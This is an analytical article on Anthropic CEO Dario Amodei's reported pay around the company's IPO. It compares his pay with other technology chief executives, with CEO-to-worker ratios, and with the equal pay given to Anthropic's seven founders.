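According to the Reuters story on KSL, some of the 2026 RSUs require continued service and others require an IPO, while Gerut reports that all of them require both. On either account, the IPO met one condition, and Amodei would lose the remaining installments if he resigned next year.

Lichtenberg reports that the filing's ownership table includes 639,500 RSUs for each founder that vest within 60 days of September 30. At the IPO price, this first payout is worth $53 million per founder, or about 80 times Dario Amodei's 2025 salary.

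#### The 2026 total

Anthropic will report these awards in 2027 at their grant-date value, which should be well below $320 million. Suppose it valued a share at $20 in February and $50 in July, and an option at 60% of the share price. The 2.4 million RSUs from February would be valued at $48 million, the options at about $17 million and the 537,000 RSUs from July at about $27 million. The awards would total about $92 million, roughly five times Amodei's reported pay for 2025.

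The IPO condition could make the reported figure much smaller. SEC rules require companies to value an award that depends on a target according to the outcome that seemed probable on the grant date. Accountants normally don't treat an IPO as probable until it happens, even when the company is preparing for one. If the rules were applied strictly, RSUs that depended on the IPO would count as zero in the total and their full value would appear in a footnote, but companies have handled this in different ways.

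Amodei's reported total for 2026 could therefore be between about $20 million and about $100 million for the same awards. Anyone comparing it with the $18 million for 2025 will need to read the footnotes first.

The SEC may also question the February options. Its staff often ask companies to justify options granted in the year before an IPO at a price far below the offer price, a problem known as "cheap stock". Anthropic would have a good answer, because outside investors agreed to a $380 billion valuation in the same month.

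### Compensation actually paid

The SEC has a second measure of executive pay, called "compensation actually paid", which reflects what happens to awards after the grant. Congress called for it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 so that shareholders could compare pay with company performance, and the SEC adopted the rule in 2022. The name is misleading because most of the amount is usually a change in the value of stock that the executive has not yet received.

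A company calculates it as follows:

1. Start with the reported total compensation for the year.
2. Subtract the grant-date value of that year's stock and option awards.
3. Add the year-end value of any of those awards that are still unvested, and the vesting-date value of any that have already vested.
4. For unvested awards from earlier years, add the rise in value during the year or subtract the fall.
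5. For earlier awards that vested during the year, do the same up to the vesting date.
6. Subtract the previous year-end value of any earlier awards that the executive lost.

There are also adjustments for pensions and for dividends on unvested stock.

Suppose a chief executive's reported pay is $18 million, including $13 million in new stock. By the end of the year, that stock is worth $40 million, and older unvested stock has risen from $20 million to $50 million. Compensation actually paid is 18 − 13 + 40 + 30, or $75 million, though the executive may have received only $5 million in cash and benefits.

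The measure can also be negative if the share price falls far enough. At large technology companies, it is often much higher than the total reported in the pay table. For Alphabet's Sundar Pichai, it was $213.9 million in 2025, compared with a reported total of $10.9 million.

No official figure exists for Amodei. The rule applies to proxy statements, the documents that public companies send shareholders before a vote, so an S-1 doesn't have to include the measure. The rule also covers only years in which the company was reporting to the SEC. Anthropic began reporting in November 2026, so its first figure should be for 2026, and it will probably never publish one for 2025.

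Without the awards, Amodei's total for 2025 is about $4.7 million. If a share was worth between $11 and $20 at the end of the year, the 2025 awards were worth around $30 million to $55 million. A rough estimate of his total with the awards is therefore $35 million to $60 million, plus any gain on older unvested awards.

If the share price ends 2026 near $121, that year's awards alone will add about half a billion dollars to Amodei's official pay figure for the year.

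### Whether Amodei "made $18 million"

News stories say that Amodei "made" $18 million in 2025, which is true only of the reported total.

| Meaning of "made" | Dario Amodei, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 |
| Salary and other compensation | $4,664,808 |
| Reported total compensation | $17,958,298 |
| Salary, other compensation, stock that vested and gains on options exercised | Not reported |
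| Compensation actually paid | No official figure; perhaps $35 million to $60 million |
| 2025 pay with the awards at the $83 IPO price | About $235 million |
| 2025 pay with the awards at $121 | About $340 million |

The best argument for grant-date value is that it measures what the board decided to give. In 2025 Anthropic's directors approved stock and options for Amodei that they understood to be worth about $13 million. The awards' value later rose to $330 million because the share price went up, which benefited every shareholder, including investors who paid for their shares. Grant-date value also stays fixed, so a reader can compare two companies' decisions without knowing how their shares did afterwards.

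The argument against this method is that most people want to know how much someone received, and the $13 million estimate is a very poor guide to that. The awards are now worth about 25 times as much, and at another company they might have become worthless. The estimate also depends on the company's choices, such as the volatility it assumes in the option formula, and, at a private company, on an appraiser's opinion of the share price.

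The $13.3 million was probably a fair estimate when the board made it, though perhaps a little low because of the discount for stock that is hard to sell. Directors may know more than the appraiser, and if Anthropic's board expected the company to grow as fast as it did, it knew it was giving away much more than $13 million. But professional investors with access to the company's accounts put billions of dollars into Anthropic in 2025, at valuations of $61.5 billion and then $183 billion. Anthropic would not have sold shares at those prices if it had foreseen a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the investors would hardly have sold them back.

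Grant-date value is therefore the right measure of the board's generosity, while the later values better show how much Amodei gained. Judged by grant-date value, the 2026 awards are better evidence of that generosity than the $330 million is. The directors approved another 537,000 RSUs for each sibling in July, when investors had just paid $58.90 a share and the company had already sent its draft IPO papers to the SEC.

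## How Amodei's pay compares with that of other chief executives

Reuters placed Dario Amodei's $18 million in the "middle of the tech CEO pack" for 2025. That is roughly right for the companies and pay measure Reuters used, but most other reasonable choices of companies or measure would rank Amodei lower. For example, Alphabet reported less pay for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, than Anthropic did for Amodei, but Pichai took ownership of $336 million of stock that year.

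### The companies in the ranking

The Reuters story on KSL compares Amodei's pay with that of the heads of Oracle, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX. His is the third-highest of the six. Microsoft, Apple and Meta are also major technology firms, and all three paid their chief executives more than Amodei received, so including them makes him sixth of nine.

| Chief executive | Company | Reported total compensation | Financial year ended |
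| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clayton Magouyrk | Oracle | $627.5 million | May 2026 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | about $96 million | June 2025 |
| Tim Cook | Apple | $74.3 million | September 2025 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $49.9 million | January 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | about $25 million | December 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $18.0 million | December 2025 |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | $10.9 million | December 2025 |
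| Andy Jassy | Amazon | $2.1 million | December 2025 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | $54,080 | December 2025 |

The amounts for Magouyrk, Pichai, Jassy and Musk come from Reuters, Nadella's from a list of top earners in People Matters, a human resources publication, and Cook's and Huang's from their companies' proxy statements. Reuters ranked Huang above Amodei without giving a figure, and the $49.9 million in the table is for Nvidia's previous financial year, which fell almost entirely in 2024. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1, so his $25 million is nearly all for security and private flights. Sam Altman of OpenAI would be the closest comparison, but OpenAI was private in 2025 and there is no comparable figure for him.

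The amounts vary so widely that a rank in the middle is a poor guide to how much anyone earned. Stanciuc called Amodei's pay typical of big technology companies, although Magouyrk's was 35 times as large.

Musk is last in the table for his pay as head of SpaceX, but he would be first for his pay as head of Tesla, which gave him a stock award in 2025. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, puts his Tesla pay for the year at $158.3 billion.

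The companies' financial years also differ. Microsoft's began in July 2024 and Oracle's ended in May 2026, so even without Nvidia the table covers 23 months. The difference matters less for Oracle than it seems, because almost all of Magouyrk's pay comes from one award in September 2025.

### Oracle's $627.5 million

Oracle promoted Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia to co-CEOs that September and granted both stock options a few days later. Gerut (2026) reports the details from Oracle's proxy statement in *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion*. Magouyrk's options were worth an estimated $621.7 million on the grant date. Adding his $950,000 salary and $4.9 million bonus gives the Reuters figure, so about 99% of that figure is an estimate of what the options might be worth.

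The options have an exercise price of $308. Oracle's shares then fell as the company borrowed heavily to build data centers. When its financial year ended on May 31, 2026, the options had no intrinsic value, so exercising them that day would have gained nothing. In late September the shares closed at $137, so the price would have to more than double before Magouyrk could profit from exercising the options.

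Even estimates of grant-date value can differ widely between sources. When Oracle announced the promotions, *Oracle's new Gen X and Millennial CEOs get stock options* (Gerut, 2025) reported that the two men's awards were worth $350 million. The proxy statement later listed the same awards at $870.4 million, about two and a half times as much.

The gap comes from the way Oracle sets the size of an award. It treats four options as equal to one share, which would be accurate if an option were worth a quarter of a share. For the estimate to come out two and a half times higher, the accountants must have valued each option at about 62% of a share:

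4 × 0.62 = 2.48, and $350 million × 2.48 = $868 million

That is close to the 59% in the previous section's worked example of the option formula. Oracle itself valued Magouyrk's award at about $250 million, which would still make him the best-paid person in the table by a wide margin.

Oracle told shareholders that it had to compete for experienced leaders in AI and cloud computing. It also argued that the worthless options show the plan is working as intended, because executives gain only if shareholders do. The point is fair but applies less well to Amodei, whose 2025 awards were probably mostly RSUs, which keep some value when the share price falls. Magouyrk, Sicilia and Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison still got cash bonuses of $4.9 million each.

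Magouyrk's reported pay was 35 times Amodei's, so Oracle's directors were far more generous than Anthropic's when they made the awards. But at Anthropic's share price on December 3, Amodei's 2025 awards were worth around $335 million, while Magouyrk would have gained nothing by exercising his options in September, because Oracle's share price was below the exercise price. His options could still become profitable to exercise if the share price rises enough before they expire.

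### Why Pichai and Jassy rank so low

Pichai's reported total for 2025 was $10,906,079, according to Alphabet's proxy statement (2026). Most of that paid for security, and none of it was stock. The other four executives in the same table, including Alphabet's top lawyer, each received between $29.1 million and $42.2 million. Their totals were higher because Alphabet gives them some stock every year, while it gives Pichai stock only once every three years.

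| Year | Pichai's reported total | Compensation actually paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $6.3 million | $267.3 million |
| 2022 | $226.0 million | $115.8 million |
| 2023 | $8.8 million | $235.1 million |
| 2024 | $10.8 million | $215.7 million |
| 2025 | $10.9 million | $213.9 million |

Because of the December 2022 award, Pichai's 2022 total is more than twenty times any other. A single year's total can therefore mislead, since he appears to be among the best-paid executives in the world in 2022 but to earn less than his deputies in 2025.

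The second column adjusts for changes in the value of stock already granted to Pichai. For 2025, the calculation starts with his reported pay of $10.9 million and adds $177.9 million for the rise in stock that was still unvested at the end of the year, $23.0 million for the rise in stock that vested during the year, and $2.1 million for dividends. The total, $213.9 million, differs from what he received. The shares that vested in 2025 were worth $336.2 million when he got them, but much of that value had built up in earlier years.

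Spreading each of Pichai's large stock awards over the period it covers is a simple way to compare his pay with that of someone who gets stock every year. His 2022 award was worth about $218 million, or $73 million for each of the next three years. Salary and security bring that to about $83 million a year, more than four times Amodei's pay.

Jassy's case is similar, but his stock grant covers a longer period. Amazon gave him about $212 million of stock in 2021, the year he became chief executive, and it vests over ten years. Spread evenly, the stock adds about $21 million a year to his $2.1 million.

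| Measure, 2025 | Amodei | Pichai | Jassy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported total compensation | $18.0 million | $10.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Pay with large awards spread over their terms | $18.0 million | about $83 million | about $23 million |
| Compensation actually paid | perhaps $35 million to $60 million | $213.9 million | $13.2 million |

Amodei ranks first of the three men on reported pay, last when the awards are spread out, and second on compensation actually paid. His figure in the last row is the rough estimate from the previous section, because Anthropic hasn't published one. His rank there would change only if the true figure were below $13.2 million or above $213.9 million.

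The second row is the best basis for comparing what the three boards decided to pay. In it, a grant of $210 million every three years counts the same as $70 million a year, and later movements in the share price have no effect. It also removes the main evidence for the claim that Amodei earned more than the heads of Alphabet and Amazon.

Reported pay should put Pichai back on top soon. In March 2026 Alphabet's board approved the next three-year award, described in Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026):

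- $84 million in RSUs that vest over three years.
- $126 million in stock that depends on how Alphabet's shares perform against those of other large companies. Pichai could receive anything from none of it to twice that amount.
- About $175 million in units of two Alphabet businesses, the driverless taxi company Waymo and the drone delivery company Wing. These pay out only if the businesses grow in value.

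The targets add up to about $385 million. Amodei's 2026 awards are also much larger than his 2025 awards, but the upper estimate of his reported total for 2026 is only about $100 million. A ranking based on 2026 pay would probably put Pichai well ahead of Amodei, even though both men will have the same jobs as in 2025.

### Compared with large companies in general

Chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, earned $22.8 million on average in 2025, according to AFL-CIO figures cited by Reuters. The AFL-CIO has tracked such pay since 1997. Amodei's total is 21% lower than that average.

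This kind of average, the mean, is the total divided by the number of people. The median is the middle amount, with half the people above it and half below. In the table of nine chief executives at the start of this section, the mean is about $100 million, and only Magouyrk earned more than that. The median is Zuckerberg's $25 million. Without Magouyrk, the mean falls to about $35 million, while the median falls only to $21.5 million.

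The AFL-CIO's figures have the same problem on a larger scale. The $22.8 million mean leaves out Musk's pay at Tesla. Including this one executive out of 500 raises the mean about fifteenfold, to $340.1 million, according to Reuters' *S&P 500 CEO pay jumps to record as Musk-inspired compensation plans spread* (2026).

Very large awards raise the mean even when Musk is excluded. The AFL-CIO (2025) reported a mean of $18.9 million for 2024, so the mean rose by $3.9 million in 2025. Shankh Mitra, who runs the property company Welltower, received a package of $813.2 million. If the AFL-CIO counted the package at that value, it added $1.6 million to the mean for 499 chief executives, equal to about two-fifths of the rise.

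The median gives a better idea of ordinary pay than the mean. For S&P 500 chief executives in 2025, it was $17.7 million, according to the yearly study by Equilar and the Associated Press (Batish, 2026). It had risen by 5.9%, much less than the mean did. Amodei's total is about $260,000 above the median.

He would fall below it without his security costs, which bring his total down to $15.2 million. The median itself would hardly change if every company left out security, because the typical chief executive gets few perks of any kind. The breakdown in Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026) shows how unusual the make-up of Amodei's pay was:

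| | Median, S&P 500 chief executives | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $1.3 million | $654,167 |
| Cash bonus | $2.7 million | probably none |
| Stock awards | $10.9 million | $13.3 million, including options |
| Option awards | none | included above |
| Perks and other compensation | $310,369 | $4.0 million |
| Total | $17.7 million | $18.0 million |

The medians do not add up to the total because each comes from a different person. Amodei's salary was half the median, and the $1.4 million he has received since July 2026 is close to it. His other compensation was 13 times the median for that category.

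The study's median is probably a little low because it leaves out newly appointed chief executives, who often get the biggest awards, as Magouyrk did. The study covers 337 chief executives who had been in the job for at least two years and whose companies filed their proxy statements between January and April.

Equilar also publishes median chief executive pay for the 500 largest public companies by revenue, which *CEO Pay Trends* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports as $16.9 million. That figure is total direct compensation, which normally excludes perks. Amodei's comparable pay, his salary and awards, was about $13.9 million, or about $3 million below the median.

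Amodei's pay was about average for an American chief executive at a large company, but below the medians for his industry and his state. It was about a fifth less than the $22.5 million median for technology in Batish's study. The median was $24.9 million in California and $33.9 million in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta.

### Pay and the size of the company

Courtney Yu of Equilar told Reuters that $18 million seemed low for a company worth $2 trillion. Larger companies usually pay more, but Anthropic was worth far less when its board decided on Amodei's 2025 pay. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. The figures in the previous section suggest that the board made the award before September, which would make the March valuation more relevant.

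Economists have measured how pay rises with size. In 2008, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier proposed a model in which companies compete for the most talented managers. A manager who can raise a company's value by 0.1% more than a rival adds $10 million at a $10 billion company and $1 billion at a $1 trillion company, so the largest companies bid the most for the best people. In the model, pay follows roughly this formula:

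pay = k × S^(1/3) × R^(2/3)

S is the value of the company, R is the value of a typical large company at the time, and k is a constant. R is the same for every company in a given year, so pay rises with the cube root of a company's value. A company worth eight times as much as another pays its chief executive about twice as much.

To apply this to Amodei, assume that the middle company in the S&P 500 was worth about $40 billion in 2025 and paid the median of $17.7 million. The formula then gives:

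| Company value | Typical pay by the formula | Amodei's $18.0 million as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $61.5 billion | $20 million | 88% |
| $183 billion | $29 million | 61% |
| $1.5 trillion | $59 million | 30% |
| $2 trillion | $65 million | 28% |

Yu's remark holds for a $2 trillion company, which would typically pay its chief executive more than three times what Amodei received. His pay was only slightly low for a company of Anthropic's value in early 2025. By September it looked clearly low, because Anthropic had tripled in value while the award stayed the same size.

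The formula gives a rough estimate of average pay but is unreliable for individual executives. It would put Jassy's pay at more than $60 million a year, for example. It also doesn't prove that large companies pay more because they compete for talent. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, two legal scholars, argue that executives have too much influence over the boards that set their pay. If so, large companies would still pay more, because an extra $10 million is harder to notice in a bigger budget.

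#### The right peer group for 2025

When a board sets pay, it normally compares its company with others in the same industry with similar revenue and market value. For Anthropic in 2025, that means technology companies worth very roughly $60 billion to $200 billion, ideally led by a founder.

Intel and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks were in that range for much of the year. People Matters lists Lip-Bu Tan of Intel at $92.9 million and Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks at $99.7 million, each more than five times Amodei's total. But both men are listed because the AFL-CIO was ranking the highest earners, so these figures don't show what such companies usually pay.

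Founders taking their companies public are in a situation closer to Amodei's, but their pay varies even more. Figma, a design software company much smaller than Anthropic, went public in July 2025. Its co-founder Dylan Field received $864.4 million that year, nearly all in stock, according to a June survey of executive pay by Fortune (2026). SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in its last full year as a private company.

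The best comparison would be with chief executives of other private AI companies, but those companies did not have to disclose pay. The technology median of $22.5 million is probably the best available substitute. The companies behind it were already public, with established revenues and shares that executives could sell, so Amodei's somewhat lower pay is about what we should expect.

### SpaceX's awards to Musk

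SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, five months before Anthropic, took a very different approach to its founder's pay. In the months before the IPO, it gave Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, Gerut reported. Both awards require SpaceX to reach certain market values. One also requires data centers in space. The other requires a Mars colony of one million people and a market value of $7.5 trillion, according to Reuters.

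Gerut estimates that Musk's awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every target, or about 9% of the company at a valuation of $7.5 trillion. The options and RSUs that Anthropic gave Amodei in 2026 cover about 0.025% of its shares. Gerut values them at $505 million if Anthropic is worth $2 trillion.

| | Musk at SpaceX | Amodei at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported pay for 2025 | $54,080 | $17,958,298 |
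| Shares in the awards before the IPO | 1.3 billion | about 4.3 million, including options |
| Possible value | $650 billion to $700 billion | about $505 million |
| Main conditions | Market value, a Mars colony, data centers in space | Staying at the company and, for at least some RSUs, an IPO |

Amodei is more likely to receive his award than Musk is. He has already met the IPO condition and now mostly has to keep his job. Musk may never receive most of his shares, which depend partly on a million people moving to Mars, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

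Supporters of awards like Musk's say that shareholders lose nothing if he fails and become very rich if he succeeds. Oracle made the same case for its options, though Musk's targets are harder. But Musk already had a strong reason to raise SpaceX's value because he owned an enormous stake in it, and it is hard to see what he would do for another $650 billion that he wouldn't have done anyway. The weakness of Amodei's awards is that they require no particular result, and the RSUs would pay out even if Anthropic's shares lost half their value.

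The pay tables may understate Musk's awards. As with RSUs that depend on an IPO, SpaceX would count the Mars award only if its condition, a colony on Mars, seemed probable on the grant date, and the company could reasonably have decided that it didn't. Musk's reported total for that year might then leave out the Mars shares altogether, even though the award is the largest to a founder at any newly public company.

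### The gap between chief executives and workers

Reuters linked Amodei's pay to a long-running complaint that the gap between chief executives' pay and everyone else's is growing, and added that critics fear AI will widen it. The AFL-CIO, the most prominent of those critics in the United States, calculates that S&P 500 chief executives earned 312 times as much as their workers in 2025, up from 285 times in 2024, excluding Musk's Tesla pay. In a report quoted by Common Dreams, it argues that such pay adds to inequality, encourages short-term decisions and is unfair to the workers who produce the profits.

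The International Trade Union Confederation and the charity Oxfam studied 1,500 companies in 33 countries and found that chief executives' pay rose by 11% in 2025, while the average worker's rose by 0.5%, Fortune (2026) reported.

Fred Redmond, the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, told Reuters that boards use Musk's pay as a reference point when they set other packages. Batish counted five packages above $100 million in the 2025 study, the most in its history, which gives Redmond's claim some support. But one of the five was Musk's, and the other four, among 337 companies, don't show whether their boards were influenced by his pay.

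#### What happened to workers' pay

The AFL-CIO reported that the typical American worker's pay was largely flat in 2025, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million*. But Equilar found that the median employee's pay at the S&P 500 companies it studied rose 4.7% to $89,744, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted was faster than inflation. Both findings can be true because most Americans don't work for such companies.

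Chen and Yu's figures for the 500 largest companies by revenue weaken the complaint further:

| | 2021 | 2025 | Rise since 2021 | Rise in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median chief executive | $14.5 million | $16.9 million | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| Median employee | $68,586 | $79,648 | 16.1% | 5.6% |

Chief executives' pay and employees' pay rose at almost the same rate over four years, with employees' pay rising slightly faster in 2025. Consumer prices rose about 19% over the same period, so pay for both groups fell slightly after inflation.

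Chen and Yu nevertheless report that the median pay ratio rose from 210 to 219 in 2025. They say this is because a small percentage of a multimillion-dollar package is more money than a larger percentage of a worker's salary. That would widen the gap in dollars, but it can't raise the ratio. The median chief executive's pay divided by the median employee's fell from about 215 to 212. The more likely explanation is that the median ratio comes from a different company than either of the other two medians, so it can rise while the ratio between those medians falls.

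The increase in inequality is clearest at the very top. Mean pay for chief executives rose by 21% because a few people received huge awards, while median pay rose by between 4% and 6%, depending on the study. Critics are right that pay is soaring for the highest earners, but Amodei, who was paid $18 million in 2025, was not one of them.

#### Whether AI will widen the gap

Redmond said AI is already holding down wages, as is a National Labor Relations Board that union leaders consider hostile. The reasoning is that if software can do part of someone's work, that person has less power to ask for a raise, and the savings go to the company's owners and to executives paid in its stock.

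Good evidence supports one half of this argument, that AI has increased pay for top executives. The clearest example is Alphabet, where the rising share price added about $200 million to Pichai's "compensation actually paid" in 2025. Oracle also cited competition for AI leaders as a reason for its very large awards.

The evidence on wages is weaker. Redmond gave Reuters no estimate of how much AI had reduced wages, and the median employee's pay was still rising in Equilar's 2025 figures. Novara Media's *CEO Income in US Hits ‘Highest-Ever’ Level* notes that workers' share of national income has fallen to its lowest level on record. AI replacing labor would cause such a fall, but other things could also cause it.

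Chief executives' pay is too small to be a main cause of the income gap between workers and owners. At $22.8 million each, the heads of the S&P 500 companies other than Tesla earned about $11.4 billion together, less than a tenth of 1% of US national income. Much of their pay also counts as employee income in the national accounts, which makes workers' share look larger. If AI widens the gap, most of the effect will come through profits and share prices rather than annual pay.

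Boards defended the awards to investors as rewards for bigger profits and higher share prices, and as a reason for executives to stay. Chen and Yu add that most of a chief executive's pay is stock that may take years to arrive, while workers get nearly all of theirs in cash. The stock may also turn out to be worthless, as Magouyrk's options show. This is a good reason to be careful with any one year's ratio, though over many years the awards have made most executives rich.

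Anthropic has not published a pay ratio. If its median employee earned $310,826, the same as Alphabet's, Amodei's total pay for 2025 would give a ratio of 58 to 1. The median ratio for S&P 500 companies is 200 to 1. A low ratio at an AI company mostly reflects a highly paid workforce, and it can change quickly with the timing of awards. Alphabet reported a ratio of 35 to 1 for 2025, but it would have been 727 to 1 with Pichai's 2022 total and the same median employee.

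## Equal pay among Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei received most of his $18 million for being a founder of Anthropic, and he would probably have received that part in any of the seven founders' jobs. His sister Daniela, the company's president, got the same salary, stock and options, and the other five founders very likely did too. In the S-1, quoted by Gerut, Anthropic says it takes "internal parity into account" in setting executives' pay and adds, "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation."

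Internal parity means setting a person's pay by comparing it with what colleagues earn. Boards usually weigh it against what other companies pay for the same job. Anthropic applies a much stricter version to its founders, but not to executives who joined later, such as its finance chief, Krishna Rao.

### Which kinds of pay are equal

"Equal compensation" could refer to salaries, to stock and option awards, or to the totals in the SEC's pay table. Founders paid equally could still own different stakes, because ownership also depends on past awards, sales and gifts.

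| | Dario and Daniela Amodei | The other five founders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | Equal: $654,167 each in 2025, and $1.4 million a year since July 2026 | Equal, according to Anthropic, which gives no amounts |
| Stock and option awards | Equal | Almost certainly equal, judging by their holdings |
| Reported total compensation | Unequal: $17.96 million and $16.4 million | Not published |
| Ownership | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

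Anthropic's statement about equal pay must refer to salary and equity. It would be wrong for reported totals, because higher security costs make Dario Amodei's total larger than his sister's.

Equal awards don't guarantee equal ownership either, because the founders can sell or give away their shares. In *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*, a Chinese financial news site's summary of Gerut's reporting, 张 writes that both Amodeis sold some shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each. The seven founders' stakes still range only from about 232 million to 244 million shares.

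Each founder also has one vote in the Founder LLC, the jointly owned company that holds their 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so the chief executive has no more say there than any of the other six.

### The evidence for the other five

The pay tables cover only executive officers. Under SEC rules, these are a company's president, the vice presidents who run its main units or functions, and anyone else who makes policy for it. Anthropic counts only two of its founders as executive officers. The other five founders are Tom Brown, the chief compute officer; Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer; Sam McCandlish, the chief architect; Chris Olah, who leads research into how AI models work internally; and Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute.

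It is a little surprising that an AI company's chief science officer doesn't count as running one of its main functions. But even a broader definition would not have put all seven founders in the table, which normally covers only five people, including the finance chief. At most two more founders would have joined the Amodeis.

The best evidence on the other five founders' pay comes from the filing's ownership table. SEC rules require this table to count shares that a person can acquire within 60 days, including through options and RSUs. Lichtenberg found 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs for each of the seven founders. Gerut found that these numbers were within a few shares of the grants Anthropic disclosed for the Amodeis, and inferred that the other five had received the same awards.

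That inference is strong for the options, because seven people would be unlikely to hold exactly the same number by chance. It is weaker for the RSUs, because the table counts only the first installment and a founder could have a larger award that vests later. The table doesn't cover cash, so the only evidence that the other five founders receive equal salaries is Anthropic's own statement. Anthropic has good reason to be truthful, because investors can sue over a material false statement in an S-1.

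If all seven founders received the same salary and awards in 2025, those salaries and awards totaled about $98 million. The pay tables show only the Amodeis' share, $28 million.

### How much of the $18 million is for being chief executive

Amodei's salary and awards came to $13.9 million, or 78% of his reported total, and his sister received the same amount. The rest of his total, apart from security and flights, also seems to match hers. He therefore received no identifiable premium for being chief executive, though the job probably raises his security costs.

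Chief executives are normally paid much more than their companies' other top executives. *The CEO Pay Slice* (2011), by Lucian Bebchuk, Martijn Cremers and Urs Peyer, found that the chief executive of a large American company received on average about 35% of the total pay of its top five executives. With five equally paid founders, each receives 20%. If Amodei had received 35% of the five founders' combined salary and awards, he would have been paid about $24 million, roughly $10 million more than he was.

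It is also possible that Anthropic equalized pay by raising the other founders to a chief executive's level. Amodei's total was close to the median for S&P 500 chief executives, and few companies pay the head of an in-house institute that much. For a leading AI scientist, $14 million was less unusual. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

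Courtney Yu of Equilar told Reuters that founders who run their companies typically "don't take in a lot in annual compensation", because they can live off the shares they already own. By that standard, Anthropic is unusual in giving its founders large new awards at all.

#### "Critical to setting our strategic direction"

Anthropic's equal-pay rule is in some tension with its statement to investors that Dario and Daniela Amodei are "critical to setting our strategic direction" and would be hard to replace. If pay followed importance, the two would earn more than the other five founders. The statement doesn't support paying Dario more than Daniela, though, because it covers both.

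Companies going public routinely warn investors that they depend on a few key people, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if one of them leaves. Unlike the warning, the seven equal awards cost shareholders money, so they are better evidence of how Anthropic treats its founders. But they don't show that the board considers all seven equally important, because it may think harmony among the founders is worth more than pay that reflects each one's role.

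### The case for equal pay

Amodei discussed the founders' original share split on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He recalled that almost everyone had told him "Seven cofounders is a disaster", and that people were even more negative about "my decision to give everyone the same amount of equity". Amodei said the arrangement worked because the founders trusted each other, and some had known or worked with one another for years. He also argued that seven people who share the company's values can pass them on to a much larger workforce than one leader could.

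All seven are still at Anthropic almost six years later, which somewhat supports his view. It is hard to know how much the equal split contributed, since people who trust each other enough to agree to one might have stayed together anyway. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's claim in its filing that a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" is one of its core advantages. Equal pay among the founders makes that claim more believable to employees.

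Equal pay also spares the founders a lot of bargaining. If their pay differed, any of the seven could compare theirs with another's and feel cheated, and every change of role would be a reason to renegotiate. Equal stakes give all seven the same financial interest in decisions they make together.

Michael Seibel, a start-up investor at Y Combinator, argues that building a valuable company takes seven to ten years, so it makes little sense to base large differences in ownership on who did more in the first few months.

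#### What research on founding teams has found

In *The First Deal* (2017), Thomas Hellmann and Noam Wasserman studied 511 new companies and found that about a third of the founding teams had split their shares equally. They argue that a team will accept an equal split unless its members' contributions differ enough to make negotiating worth the trouble. Equal splits were less common where founders differed in business experience, in how much money they had put in, or in whether they had come up with the original idea.

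Companies with equal splits also got lower valuations from their first outside investors, but further tests suggested that the split itself was not the cause. A team that avoids a difficult conversation about shares may have other weaknesses, such as negotiating poorly with investors.

Anthropic doesn't fit that description well. Amodei says he decided on the equal split himself, against advice, so he apparently could have taken more. The seven founders also had similar backgrounds, since they all came from OpenAI, and similar teams are the most likely to split equally.

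Nicola Breugst, Holger Patzelt and Philipp Rathgeber followed eight start-up teams for *How should we divide the pie?* (2015). Teams grew closer when members thought the equity split was fair and drifted apart when they thought it was unfair. An equal split can seem unfair to someone who does most of the work. Eight teams is a very small sample, but the finding fits Amodei's account, in which trust came first.

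All of this research is about how founders first divide shares, usually in a company with a few employees and no revenue. It is much less useful for deciding whether a company worth $1.5 trillion should give its founders identical new awards every year.

### The case against, and whether equality will last

The founders' jobs are very different. A chief executive, unlike the head of a research team, answers for the whole company. Equal pay also means the board can't use money to reward a founder who does exceptionally well or to respond to one who does little. The awards depend mainly on staying at the company, so a founder who stopped contributing would keep receiving the same stock as the others until someone changed the rule or removed that founder.

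Equal pay also makes it harder to retain the founders. Rival companies value them differently, and Anthropic can't raise its offer to the one most likely to leave without raising it for all seven. Past equity gives them little reason to stay, because they keep their vested shares if they quit. The unvested part of the 2026 awards gives them a much stronger reason. If all seven received what the Amodeis did, each founder's awards are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic has kept pay equal partly by making the awards that large.

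Equal treatment of the founders costs Amodei mostly in ownership. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes his stake as one of the smallest for a founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. A few million dollars more in annual pay would hardly change that.

Robin Ferracone, founder of the pay consultancy Farient Advisors, told Gerut that Anthropic's "egalitarian approach" is unusual and that seven is a relatively large number of founders. Data from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, are consistent with her view. Among companies formed in 2024, a little under half of those with two founders split their shares equally, compared with about a quarter of those with three.

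Ferracone added that such arrangements usually change over time, as awards vest and pay becomes more closely tied to people's positions. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were an exception. They owned almost identical stakes when the company went public in 2004, and both soon cut their salaries to $1 and took no new stock, even after Page became chief executive in 2011. Equal pay was easier to maintain in their case because there were only two of them and their pay was close to zero.

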